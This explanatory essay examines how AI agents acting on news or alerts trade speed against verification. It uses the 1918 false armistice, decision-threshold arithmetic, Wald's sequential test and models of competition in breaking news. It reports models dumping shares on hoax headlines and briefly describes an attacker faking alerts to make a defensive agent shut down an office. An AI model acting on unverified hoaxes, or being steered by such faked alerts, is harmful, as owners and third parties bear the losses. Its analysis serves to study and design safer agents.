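# Speed and verification in AI agents that act on incoming information

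## Acting on reports before they are confirmed

An AI agent is a system that uses an artificial intelligence model to take actions as well as give answers. It may send a message, buy shares, block an account or publish a text. Some agents act on news, messages or data feeds, and some of the information they receive is false. The people who set up such an agent must decide how much checking a report needs before the agent acts on it. Checking takes time, during which the price may move, an intruder may get further into the network, or a competitor may act first.

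News agencies have faced much the same choice for well over a century. Because their rules and many of their mistakes are public, the agencies are a useful though imperfect comparison.

### Agents that act on what they read

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, included only systems that could work with little human oversight, break a broad objective into steps, change their surroundings through software tools, and cope with new or loosely worded tasks. A program that only trades might fail the last test, but that hardly matters for the question of speed and checking, where the important property is the power to change something. A chatbot mostly does harm through a person who acts on its output, whereas an agent, as Staufer and colleagues point out, can do the harm directly.

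Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the American brokerage Robinhood opened trading agents based on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers in September 2026. A customer can tell the agent in plain English to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or to run a strategy overnight. Customers can cap the size of trades and can choose whether the agent must ask before each transaction. Systems of this type normally use news as an input. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 academic designs, and 14 of them use it.

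Other agents guard computer networks. If a warning comes in that a laptop is sending files to an unknown server, the agent can cut the laptop off from the network before a human analyst has opened the case. One commercial product does something similar for user accounts. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), it contains threats in Microsoft 365 and Google's office software by itself when its confidence in the threat is high. Attackers create the need for speed. In early December 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* that intruders were using AI agents to work faster and against more targets, although their techniques were not new. Two days later, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment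 of agentic AI intrusions* that the agency wanted quicker containment and authorization in advance.

An agent could also do the job of a news agency. It might read a court ruling, a company's quarterly results or a river gauge, then write a one-line report and send it to subscribers. The agent's action in this case is publishing, and a mistake causes harm through the people who believe it.

### From arrival to correction

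An agent that uses a report receives it, decides what to do, and then acts. If the report was false, correction follows, when somebody finds the mistake and tries to repair it.

Wang and Saxena built a simulated stock market that shows how a false report can move a price. The market trades one company's stock, whose true value stays at $100 a share. Several hundred agents hold 300 shares each and trade as often as three real language models did in tests of similar situations. (None of the three was among the strongest models of late 2026.) Ten minutes into the simulated hour, nearly every agent receives an unsourced headline saying that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, is investigating the company over accounting irregularities. Each agent makes a decision once every four minutes, which is how long one round of reasoning took in a published trading system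 that the researchers timed. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sold everything it held in every test with this headline, so the simulated agents do the same. In one run with 400 agents, the price stays at $100 until the sell orders reach the market about four minutes after the headline, and then it drops to about $91.

The price recovers within minutes, because the simulation also contains traders who know what the share is worth and buy it while it is cheap. With 400 agents, the agents' owners still end up 5.2% poorer on average, because their shares were sold at the low price. These percentages apply to a thinly traded share. The same orders would lower the price less in a deeper market, such as that for a large company's shares, but the order of events would be the same.

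Latency is the time between receiving information and acting on it. Verification is checking whether a report is true before relying on it. An agent can be slow to act without verifying anything. In the simulation, the agents took minutes to act, but they spent that time working out what to do if the headline was true and did not check whether it was.

An agent can raise a false alarm by acting on a false report, as the simulated sellers did. It can also miss a true report or act on it too late. Reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. If the agent requires stronger evidence before acting, it will act on fewer false reports, but some true reports will not meet the standard, or will meet it only after the chance to act has passed. A better check can reduce both errors by distinguishing true reports from false ones more accurately, but it generally takes longer,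 and the delay makes some actions late.

Wang and Saxena tested the models on replays of several hoaxes that had moved real markets, including a message that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. The DeepSeek model and Google's Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions on each of these hoaxes. OpenAI's Luna kept its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and 307 of those answers included a statement that the item needed confirmation. If the explosion had been real, the same answer would have left Luna holding shares in a falling market. But all three models sold all their shares in a replay of the fake press release of 2000 about Emulex, a technology company that lost $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes.

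The study also measured the tradeoff between the two errors by adding an automatic halt to the simulated market, which freezes new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually fast. With the threshold set at three standard deviations of normal one-minute movement, the halt stopped 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour when nothing had happened. At five standard deviations, needless halts fell to 1.5 an hour, but a real crash had to go further before the rule took effect. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how quickly the value of acting fades, and it can be calculated once those figures are known.

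### What a news agency does

A news agency, or wire service, gathers news and sells it to newspapers, broadcasters, websites, banks and trading firms. The Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse are the best known. When something urgent happens, an agency sends a one-line alert before it has a full story. Many customers subscribe to more than one agency and can see whose alert came first, and on news that moves markets, the agencies compete to be first by seconds.

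That puts a news agency editor in a position close to an AI agent's. The editor has an unconfirmed report, a rival who may already have it, and customers who will republish it or trade on it as soon as it appears. The editor can rarely retract it before it has had an effect.

News agencies are also unusually open about their standards and mistakes. They publish rules for what a journalist must have before sending a report, and they issue public corrections to fix errors and withdrawals to retract whole reports. Developers of AI agents disclose much less. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries in their index of products.

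### The false armistice of 7 November 1918

On 7 November 1918 the United Press, an American news agency, wrongly reported that Germany had signed an armistice and that the First World War was over, four days before the fighting ended.

The sender was the agency's president, Roy Howard, who was in the French port of Brest waiting for a ship home. Howard later described the day in *Peace Before It Came*. He heard the rumour soon after nine in the morning but did not send it, because nobody could tell him it was official. Shortly after four in the afternoon he called on Admiral Henry B. Wilson, the commander of US naval forces in France, who had just received a message from the naval attaché in Paris announcing the armistice. Howard asked whether he could send the news if it was official. Wilson assured him it was and lent him an aide to help at the cable office. The cable was on its way to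 New York about ten minutes after the two men met. It gave times for the signing and the end of the fighting, but did not name Wilson or the embassy as the source.

Howard knew that anything he filed from Brest might beat his rivals by hours, because press telegrams from Paris often took three to seven hours to reach Brest, where messages went straight on to New York. Wartime censors should still have stopped him, but they had gone out to join the celebrations and never saw the cable, according to both Howard and the historian James Smith in The Baron's *Reuters and the False Armistice of 7 November 1918*. In *The Ambassador in France (Sharp) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador reported at the time that the censor had passed the cable, though he had only heard this from the United Press's man in Paris.

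The attaché's message rested on a misunderstanding. Stewart (2023), in *G-2 Tracks Origins of the False Armistice (9 NOV 1918)*, recounts the inquiry that an American intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Cabot Ward, finished two days later. The Germans had announced a local cease-fire by radio so that their delegates could cross the front line, and somebody who intercepted the message thought it meant a general cease-fire. French and American offices in Paris then passed the report along by telephone until it reached the embassy. Howard came to prefer another explanation, that a German agent had telephoned the embassy, but he based it largely on later conversations with intelligence officers, whereas Ward had traced the calls soon after they were made.

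Ward had also heard the news on the morning of the 7th, from a captain who called it "absolutely reliable and authentic", but he did not believe it. The German delegation had left Berlin only the evening before, and it could hardly have reached the French over roads ruined by the war, let alone met them and signed. That first check took only a moment's thought. Ward then sought confirmation from French intelligence, got none, and warned his commander that the report was doubtful. Howard also remembered reading on the 6th that the delegates had set out, but he took this as a sign that an armistice was only hours away. He had waited most of a day for somebody in authority to vouch for the story, but he seems not to have considered whether it could be true.

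The cable reached New York shortly before noon, and by mid-afternoon most American towns had the news. At four o'clock the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, telegraphed Paris that his department and the War Department had learned there was "no foundation for story" (Lansing (1918), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Sharp)*). The United Press still stood by its report because its general manager in New York reasoned that Howard would never have sent it if he had any doubt. Howard had filed a second cable about two hours after the first, after Wilson told him the news was "unconfirmable", but it did not reach the agency until shortly before noon the next day. The false report therefore stood for about a day, and the agency's own explanation, published under the headline *Claims Commander at Brest Made Announcement of Signing Armistice*, also put the gap at almost 24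 hours.

Reuters made the same mistake in Britain but retracted it much sooner. Smith found that its bulletin reached some newspapers soon after four in the afternoon, and that by 4:25 Reuters was telling editors to cancel it. Several evening papers had apparently published it within minutes. In many places the warnings never reached everyone who had heard the story. Workers left factories to celebrate, and coal mines in South Wales closed for lack of miners.

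### Where the comparison is weak

When a news agency publishes a false report, the harm comes through people who act on it, and some of them check first. In 1918 the State and War Departments received the same false news from an American attaché in Paris and withheld it while they waited for separate verification. Some British papers held back the Reuters bulletin after being warned. When an AI agent spends money, deletes files or blocks a payment, there may be nobody to check the report before the harm is done. Robinhood's optional confirmation adds a person who can check, but it delays the action until that person answers.

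Mistakes are also repaired differently. A news agency can only follow a false alert with another message and hope that it overtakes the first, whereas an agent's options depend on the action it took. Some actions are easy to undo if the report proves false. Isolating an ordinary office laptop from the network is probably one, since somebody can reconnect it. Isolating a machine that runs hospital equipment may do harm that reconnecting it can't undo. A sale made at the bottom of a panic still stands after the headline that caused it is exposed as false, and a deleted file with no backup is gone. Newsroom experience may therefore lead us to overestimate the danger of haste for some of an agent's actions and underestimate it for others.

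Delay also does a different kind of harm in network defense than in a newsroom. If the armistice report had been true and the United Press had held it until evening, the agency itself would have borne most of the loss. A rival might have had the story first, and readers would have learned of the peace a few hours later. A network's defenders are racing an intruder, and if they wait for confirmation they may lose the data they are protecting. They cannot simply adopt a newsroom's habit of holding a doubtful story until someone confirms it.

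## How much checking is worth the delay

An agent that receives a report can act on it at once, ignore it, or spend time finding out more. If the opportunity shrinks while the agent checks, the delay reduces what it can gain, even if it has no competitor. A competitor would make waiting more harmful, but the calculation would begin the same way.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a report is true. If it is true, acting on it leaves the agent's owner better off by an amount G than doing nothing would. If it is false, acting leaves the owner worse off by L. The expected value of acting, meaning the average result over many reports like this one, is

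pG − (1 − p)L

Acting beats doing nothing when this is above zero, which happens when

p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. With G at 10 and L at 20, it is 20/30, or about 0.67, so an agent that cannot check should act on a report that is 80% likely to be true. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G.

G includes any harm that acting prevents. If an owner would lose 10 by holding shares through a real price fall, G is 10, even though selling earns no profit.

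Medical researchers have long used the same rule for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe a version in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with G and H with L gives the formula above. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to language models. In one of their cases, a college is deciding whether to support a student who may drop out. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then drops out, so the college should step in once the probability of dropping out reaches about 9%.

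Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which can happen when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. A trading agent could make a similar mistake. If p is the probability that a regulator is investigating a company, G should be the average gain over all real investigations, including those that barely move the share price. If p is the probability that the price will fall, G should be the gain when it does fall. In that case p already accounts for the times the price holds steady, so reducing G for them as well would make the agent too cautious.

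### The value of one more check

Suppose a check takes one minute, and 95% of true reports and 10% of false ones pass it. The agent acts only if the report passes every check. The gain from acting on a true report falls from 10 to 8 after one check and to 6 after two, while the loss from acting on a false one stays the same. The checks are independent, so a false report that passes the first is no more likely than any other false report to pass the second.

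| Checks before acting | Gain if true | Chance that the report is true and the agent acts | Chance that it is false and the agent acts | Expected value, L = 20 | Expected value, L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | −112.00 |
| One | 8 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 5.68 | −5.92 |
| Two | 6 | 0.722 | 0.002 | 4.29 | 3.13 |

One check is best when L is 20, and two are best when L is 600. Ignoring the report has a value of zero, so when L is 600 it is better than acting after only one check, which has a negative value.

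When L is 20, the first check is worthwhile because it prevents an average loss of 3.60 from false alarms. It adds a loss of 1.52 by delaying true reports and 0.40 by wrongly rejecting some of them, so the net gain is 1.68. The second check adds almost as much loss, 1.75, but prevents only 0.36 because few false reports are left to catch. When L is 600, catching those reports prevents a loss of 10.80, far more than the second check adds. These figures imply that the agent should act at once if L is below about 11, check once if it is between 11 and 97, and take another minute to check again if it is above 97.

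The calculation and the action threshold are both simpler in odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the report is true. True reports pass a check 9.5 times as often as false ones (0.95 divided by 0.10), so each pass multiplies the odds by 9.5. Acting beats doing nothing when the odds are greater than L/G.

| Checks passed | Odds that the report is true | Probability | Odds needed to act, L = 20 | Odds needed to act, L = 600 |
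|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.800 | 2.0 | 60 |
| One | 38 | 0.974 | 2.5 | 75 |
| Two | 361 | 0.997 | 3.3 | 100 |

The required odds rise with each row because G shrinks. At L = 600, a report that has passed one check is 97% likely to be true, but acting on it would still be a mistake.

In the example with L at 20, an agent that acts at once loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average to false alarms. An instant and perfect check would prevent all of that loss, so no check could be worth more than 4. A check is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned this into a rule with two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them. With L still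 at 20, the thresholds for an agent that can make a single one-minute check are about 0.21 and 0.88, so it should act immediately on a report that is 90% likely to be true.

### Wald's sequential test

An agent can decide after each result whether it needs another check, instead of fixing the number of checks in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this during the Second World War. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* describes how the problem arose. The US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and the standard method fixed the number of firings beforehand, at 1,000 for example. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer would often see much sooner that one design was plainly better. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to Wald,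 who published the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

For each result, the agent calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that result if the report is true divided by the probability if it is false. In the example, a pass has a ratio of 9.5 and a failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.90, or 1/18. The agent multiplies the ratios as results come in. (Adding their logarithms is equivalent, which is why people often describe the method as adding up evidence.) The agent acts if the running product reaches an upper boundary A and drops the report if it falls to a lower boundary B. Otherwise, it checks again.

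The boundaries depend on the error rates that the agent's owner will accept. Let α be the share of false reports on which the agent may act, and β the share of true reports that it may drop. Wald's formulas are

A = (1 − β) / α

B = β / (1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 10%, A is 18 and B is about 0.105. One pass brings the product to 9.5, which is still below A, and a second brings it to 90, so the agent acts. If the first check fails, the product falls to 0.056, which is below B, and the agent stops without acting. If the first check passes and the second fails, the product is 0.53, which is between B and A, so the agent keeps checking.

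This rule needs about 2.0 checks on average when the report is true and 1.2 when it is false, because most false reports fail the first check. The agent would act on about 1.1% of false reports and drop about 5.2% of true ones. Both rates are well inside the limits because each result is strong evidence, so the product usually overshoots a boundary. QuantEcon's simulation, with the same limits but a different kind of evidence, produced error rates of 1.2% and 2.2%.

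Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with both error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) point out that this holds both when a report is true and when it is false, so no such test can save time on true reports by taking longer on false ones.

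The proof assumes that the observations are independent and all of the same kind, and that there are only two possibilities. News reports often have more than two possible explanations. In November 1918, a test that allowed only for "armistice" or "nothing" would have counted every sign of the local cease-fire as evidence for the armistice. Independent observations are also hard to get, since a second source may have copied the first.

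The test also minimises the number of checks, which is not the same as maximising what the owner gains. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* connects the two. The decision-maker starts with a probability and incurs a fixed loss for each observation and a known loss for each kind of error. The best policy is a Wald test. In the lecture's example, each error carries a loss of 25 and each observation a loss of 1.25, and the decision-maker should keep observing while the probability is between 0.256 and 0.794. In 500 simulated runs, the decision-maker made 2.82 observations on average and was right 80% of the time. Doubling the loss per observation led to fewer observations and more mistakes. If that loss reaches GL/(G + L), or 6.67 when G is 10 and L is 20, no check is worth making, however good it is.

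Those cutoffs stay fixed because nothing in that problem changes with time. When the opportunity is fading, the agent has to keep recalculating them.

Researchers have begun to use the method with language models as the checkers. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), a decision-maker puts the same yes-or-no question to several models, whose answers are unreliable and take varying amounts of time, and adds up the evidence until the total reaches a boundary. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) adds up evidence in a similar way over the steps of an agent's work to estimate whether its final answer is correct.

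### Actions that can be undone

L is the loss that remains after any repair, so an action that is easy to reverse has a low threshold. If undoing a mistaken action in the example reduced L from 20 to 2, the threshold would drop from 0.67 to 0.17. Acting at once would then be worth 7.60, against 6.04 after one check, so the check would no longer be worth the minute it takes.

That is only true if somebody discovers the mistake in time. If the repair works nine times out of ten and the full loss of 20 follows otherwise, L averages 3.8 and the agent should still act at once. If it works only half the time, L averages 11 and checking first is slightly better (5.86 against 5.80). A way to undo an action therefore has to come with a way to find out that the report was false.

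At the other extreme, the threshold approaches 1 as the damage from a wrong action grows. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on agents that take spoken instructions, notes that people can usually describe this damage only in words, such as "hard to undo", which someone still has to turn into at least rough numbers. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, did so for robots that follow written instructions. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 3 for carrying out an impossible one, and 1 for asking an unnecessary question. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is safe, the robot goes ahead when it is more than 94.7% sure. If the only doubt is whether the task is possible, the threshold is 66.7%. Raising the penalty for unsafe actions makes the robot ask more questions but does not make it refuse more often, because asking avoids the harm at a lower penalty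 than refusing.

Derner tested the scheme on text with three small language models, and it let through none of 142 unsafe instructions. But each decision took eleven model responses, compared with one for a simple prompt, and Derner's evaluation doesn't penalize the extra time. That delay is usually acceptable for a robot arm but may be too long for a trading agent.

### Fading opportunities and weak checks

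When L is 20, the first check is worthwhile if at least 5.8 of the original gain of 10 remains when it finishes. If a minute's delay cut the gain to 5, the agent would do better to act immediately. A ten-second check might still be worth doing, even if it caught fewer false reports.

The quality of the check matters most when a mistake would cause a very large loss. At L = 20, a single check is better than acting immediately, even if it passes half of all false reports. At L = 600, two checks are worth 3.13 if each passes 10% of false reports, but if each passes 20%, their value falls to −0.47 and the agent should ignore the report. An owner with only a rough idea of a check's error rate can't tell which of these last two cases applies.

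Sometimes checking means asking a stronger model or a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a threshold for when a junior agent should pass a task to a senior one. If the junior agent has finished its own work, it should ask when its probability of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior agent's probability of being right, γ is the penalty for asking, and L is the penalty for an error. (The full formula adds a term for the penalty attached to any steps the junior agent still has to take.) Suppose the senior agent is right 95% of the time and the penalty for asking is 1. The threshold is 0.90 when the penalty for an error is 20, and only 0.948 when it is 600. The threshold can't rise above 0.95, because above that the junior agent would be asking somebody less reliable than itself.

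### When the probability is wrong

All of these calculations start from p. An agent is well calibrated if about 80% of the reports to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. If only 60% of them do, acting at once in the basic example loses 2 on average instead of earning 4. An agent that checks once still earns 3.76, so the check also protects against a poor starting estimate. The protection is weaker at L = 600, where an agent that checks twice would earn only 0.85, and would lose money if half the reports were false.

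In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss for an agent that chooses between acting and asking a human. They also tested eight language models on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments, and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% when it was 78%, but its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low in some conditions and 27 too high in others. These models are not recent, and newer ones may estimate their accuracy better, but an owner would have to measure that for the task in hand.

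Small doubts also add up. An agent that hears a spoken order has to know whether the speaker was addressing it, who was speaking and what they said. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* shows that an agent 95% sure of each is only about 86% sure of all three. Similarly, an agent acting on a news report may need to be right about both who issued a statement and what it means.

A good estimate is of little use if the agent ignores it. Yamin and colleagues asked six small models for a probability and a decision in the same response. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability the model had just given. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first reduced the share to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, though reasoning takes time. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer a question only if their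 chance of being right was above a stated threshold. In prompts that spelled out how to abstain, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained more when it was less confident, although it gave its confidence too little weight relative to the threshold in its instructions.

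Moon had the model estimate p and let ordinary software compare the estimate with the threshold, but found that this only partly solved the problem. The software applied the threshold consistently. However, when Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the results at a threshold of 0.75 were worse than those from telling the model that it could abstain.

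### When to act early

An agent should act on a report that is probably false if the opportunity is brief enough or important enough. Doctors, for example, may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*.

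Hazard warnings have the same structure. Suppose a river gauge upstream of a town reports a sudden surge, and only one in ten such readings is real. A prompt warning gains 100 if the flood is real, and a needless evacuation loses 5. The threshold for warning is then below 5%, and warning at once has an expected value of 5.5. A check as good as the one in the earlier example would prevent most false alarms, but if it took half the time people have to evacuate, and so halved the gain, the expected value would fall to 4.3.

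The weak point in this argument is the cost of a false alarm. Nine out of ten of these warnings would be false, and people who have evacuated for nothing several times may stay at home in a real flood. L should include that harm. If it raised L from 5 to 12, warning at once would be worth −0.8 and checking first would be worth 3.7.

Delay also helps an intruder in a computer network, but how early an agent should act depends on the machine. Suppose isolating an office laptop prevents a loss of 10 if the intrusion is real and loses 1 in work if it isn't. The agent should then isolate the laptop at any probability above 9% and can investigate afterwards. For a machine that runs hospital equipment, the loss from a false alarm might be 200, which would raise the threshold to 95% if isolation still prevented a loss of 10. CISA wants containment to be authorized in advance, and that is easier to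 justify for the laptop than for the hospital machine. But the loss from isolating one laptop is small only while the others are still working, so an intruder who learned of the low threshold could fake warnings about hundreds of laptops at once and have the defenders' own agent shut down the office.

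## How a race to be first changes the decision

In the example with L at 20, the agent had no competitor, and one check raised the expected value from 4.00 to 5.68. Now suppose that a rival has the same report and will act on it within the minute. If the agent checks first, its gain from a true report falls to 2, because the rival has already taken most of the gain. Checking first is then worth 1.12 (0.76 × 2 − 0.02 × 20), while acting at once is still worth 4. The owner now does better if the agent skips the check, even though the report and the check are as reliable as before.

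Economists call it pre-emption when a rival reports or acts first. An owner rarely knows in advance whether this will happen. If checking for a minute leaves a gain of 8 when the rival is slower and 2 when it is faster, the check is still worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the race is below about 37%.

A rival also raises the loss, L, above which the agent should check first. This threshold is about 11 without a rival and 36 with one that is sure to act within the minute. The difference matters when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose a false alarm does 60 of damage in total, of which 20 falls on the agent's owner. Counting everyone's losses, checking is worth 0.32 and acting at once is worth −4, so society is better off if the agent checks. The owner counts only the 20, which is below 36, and skips the check. These figures treat the whole reward for being first as a gain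 to society, so they understate the case for checking if part of the reward only moves from one owner to another.

Two owners can trap each other in this way. Suppose that coming second reduces the gain by 6 and a minute's delay reduces it by 2, as before. If both agents act at the same moment, each is first half the time. Each owner's expected value depends on what both agents do.

| | Rival acts at once | Rival checks first |
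|---|---|---|
| Agent acts at once | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Agent checks first | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The owner earns more by skipping the check, whatever the rival does. But if both owners skip it, each earns 1.6, whereas each would earn 3.5 if both checked. If coming second reduced the gain by less than about 4.6, each owner would earn more by checking, whatever the other did. A rule that reduces the advantage of coming first could therefore lead both to check.

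### Shahanaghi's model of breaking news

In this example, the agent gets the reward for being first whether or not anybody trusts it, while a news agency's reward depends on trust. *Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2022) presents a mathematical model of firms that want to be first but also want readers to believe them.

Several firms hear the same story and agree on the probability p that it is true. Each looks for confirmation, for instance from a contact in the police. If the story is true, confirmation reaches each firm at a constant rate λ, so the chance of getting it in the next minute is the same however long the firm has been looking. If the story is false, confirmation never comes, so a lack of confirmation is evidence against the story. For example, if a single firm starts at 80% and takes an hour on average to confirm a true story, its estimate drops to about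 35% after two hours without confirmation.

Each firm can report once, at any moment. It reports as soon as it has confirmation, but it can also report without any, which Shahanaghi calls faking. (A faked report may still turn out to be true.) The nth firm to report earns

kₙα if the story is true

kₙα − β if the story is false

Here kₙ is the reward for reporting in nth place, which is never larger for a later place than for an earlier one. The penalty for an error is β. Credibility, α, is the audience's belief that the firm had confirmation when it reported. The audience can't see whether a particular report was confirmed, but it knows how often firms fake in general. If a firm fakes at rate b,

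α = λp / (λp + b)

so a firm whose confirmed reports arrive three times as often as its faked ones has a credibility of 0.75.

A firm with no competitors can afford to wait, since nobody will take the story from it. If the story is true, it will report sooner or later and earn kα either way. Faking only makes a difference if the story is false, when it earns kα − β instead of nothing. The firm therefore fakes whenever kα is greater than β, and the audience, expecting this, trusts it less. The two settle where kα equals β, or at full credibility if the penalty is at least as large as the reward:

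α = the smaller of β/k and 1

With k at 10 and β at 6, credibility is 0.6. If the story is 80% likely, the firm earns 4.8 on average. It would earn 8 if it never faked a report and readers knew that. Shahanaghi proves that a monopolist that could commit in advance would always wait for confirmation and so would never publish an error. Without that ability, the firm is tempted to publish without confirmation as soon as readers trust it, because an unconfirmed report earns the same trust as a confirmed one. Readers foresee this temptation and discount all the firm's reports, including the honest ones.

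### Two firms and one prize

Now let two firms compete, with nothing for the firm that comes second. The reward is 10 and the penalty is 12, so a monopolist would always be honest. Suppose both firms plan to wait for confirmation. If the story is true, each will be first half the time, so waiting is worth 5p to each of them. Faking at once secures the reward but risks the penalty, so it is worth 10 − 12(1 − p), or 12p − 2. Faking is the better choice when

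12p − 2 > 5p

which means when p is above 2/7. Each firm is honest only if the story is at most about 29% likely.

When N firms compete for a single prize and the penalty β is at least as large as the reward k, firms stay honest only about stories whose likelihood is at most (β − k)/(β − k/N). With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 12, five firms would be honest only about stories that are up to 20% likely. Keeping two firms honest about a story that is 80% likely would require a penalty of 30, three times the reward.

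Firms are more careful with unlikely stories because these carry a high risk of the penalty and a low risk of pre-emption, as no rival can confirm something false. The race does the most harm with stories that people already half believe, such as that of an armistice in November 1918.

The rate of confirmation, λ, does not appear in the condition. If both firms confirm stories twice as fast, each is still first half the time, and the temptation to fake at any given p is unchanged. Faster checking helps in this model only because a false story loses its plausibility sooner.

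Above the limit, each firm fakes at unpredictable moments, just often enough that it gains nothing by faking a little earlier or later. Solving Shahanaghi's differential equation for the resulting credibility gives about 0.47 in this example when the story is 80% likely. More than half of the reports at that point are therefore unconfirmed, but only about 11% are false, because most stories that look this likely are true. Each firm earns about 2.3 on average, whereas each would earn 4 if both always waited for confirmation.

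### Quick reports and copied reports

A firm that waits risks losing the prize, so it will wait only if a later report earns more. In the model, later reports earn more because readers trust them more. If each firm needs an hour on average to confirm a true story, credibility in the example rises from 0.47 at the start to 0.83 after about 40 minutes of silence, and reaches 1 after about 70. Readers are therefore right to distrust very early reports, and their distrust gives firms some reason to slow down. Shahanaghi finds one exception, which occurs when even the last firm to report earns at least as much as the penalty. In that case, coming later does no harm, and credibility stays constant.

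Suppose the firms think a story is 50% likely to be true, and a competitor with a credibility of 0.8 publishes it. Their estimate immediately rises to 90% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), which cuts the expected penalty for an unconfirmed report by four-fifths. Some of them may then publish without confirming anything, which Shahanaghi calls the copycat effect. In one simulated run, this faking jumped after each of the first four reports.

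In the model, firms copy only if second place earns a reward. If only the first firm earns anything, the others have no reason to fake once it has reported. A much smaller reward for later places can also deter copying, despite the extra confidence firms gain from the first report. But where agencies sell to different customers, a second report usually has some value, so four matching reports may rest on a single confirmation or on none. In April 2025, for example, news outlets repeated a false report that the United States would pause its new tariffs.

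Adding another competitor at first lowers credibility, because each firm is more likely to lose the race. Later it can raise credibility, because another firm's silence is further evidence that the story is false. In an extension of the model, firms that take longer to confirm a story fake more, because waiting is riskier for them.

### When competition improves checking

*The newsroom dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. The outlets in its model also want to be first, but they care about their reputation for research ability.

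Two outlets each receive a free tip about a question with two possible answers, such as whether a minister is corrupt. Each tip is right with probability π, which is more than half. An outlet can publish its tip at once or spend one more period on research, which always reveals the truth. Only half of all outlets can do research, and only the outlet itself knows whether it can. Research is more expensive for some stories than for others, and a capable outlet would research a few stories for its own satisfaction.

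The first outlet to publish receives the scoop value, v, and the two outlets split it if they publish at the same time. Each outlet also earns its reputation, which is the audience's estimate of the probability, between 0 and 1, that it is capable. The audience sees who published first and eventually learns who was right, but it doesn't see how long either outlet spent on the story.

An outlet on its own has a weak reason to do research. Its tip would often have been right anyway, and readers can't tell a researched answer from a lucky one. If γ(R) and γ(W) are its reputations after a right and a wrong story, it does the research only when the cost is at most

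(1 − π)(γ(R) − γ(W))

A competitor gives a capable outlet a way to show its ability. If one outlet publishes at once and the other publishes later, readers can infer that the later one was doing research, which only a capable outlet can do, so its reputation rises to 1. But doing research loses the outlet half the value of a scoop, whatever its rival does. It misses its half of a shared scoop if the rival publishes at once, and it gets half a scoop instead of a whole one if the rival also does research.

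If tips are right 70% of the time and research costs are spread evenly between −0.1 and 2, Pant and Trombetta's formulas imply that a capable outlet with no rival researches 5% of its stories. With a rival, it researches 28% if there is no scoop value, 17% if the scoop value is 0.5, and 2% if it is 1.1. In this example, competition increases research as long as the scoop value is below roughly 1, the most an outlet could gain by going from the worst possible reputation to the best.

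The result also depends on readers knowing the order of publication and nothing more about timing. The next table uses the same figures, with a scoop value of 0.5.

| What readers can see | Stories researched by a capable outlet with no rival | With one rival |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether each story was right | 5% | 0% |
| Also who published first | 5% | 17% |
| Also whether each outlet took time for research | 33% | 19% |

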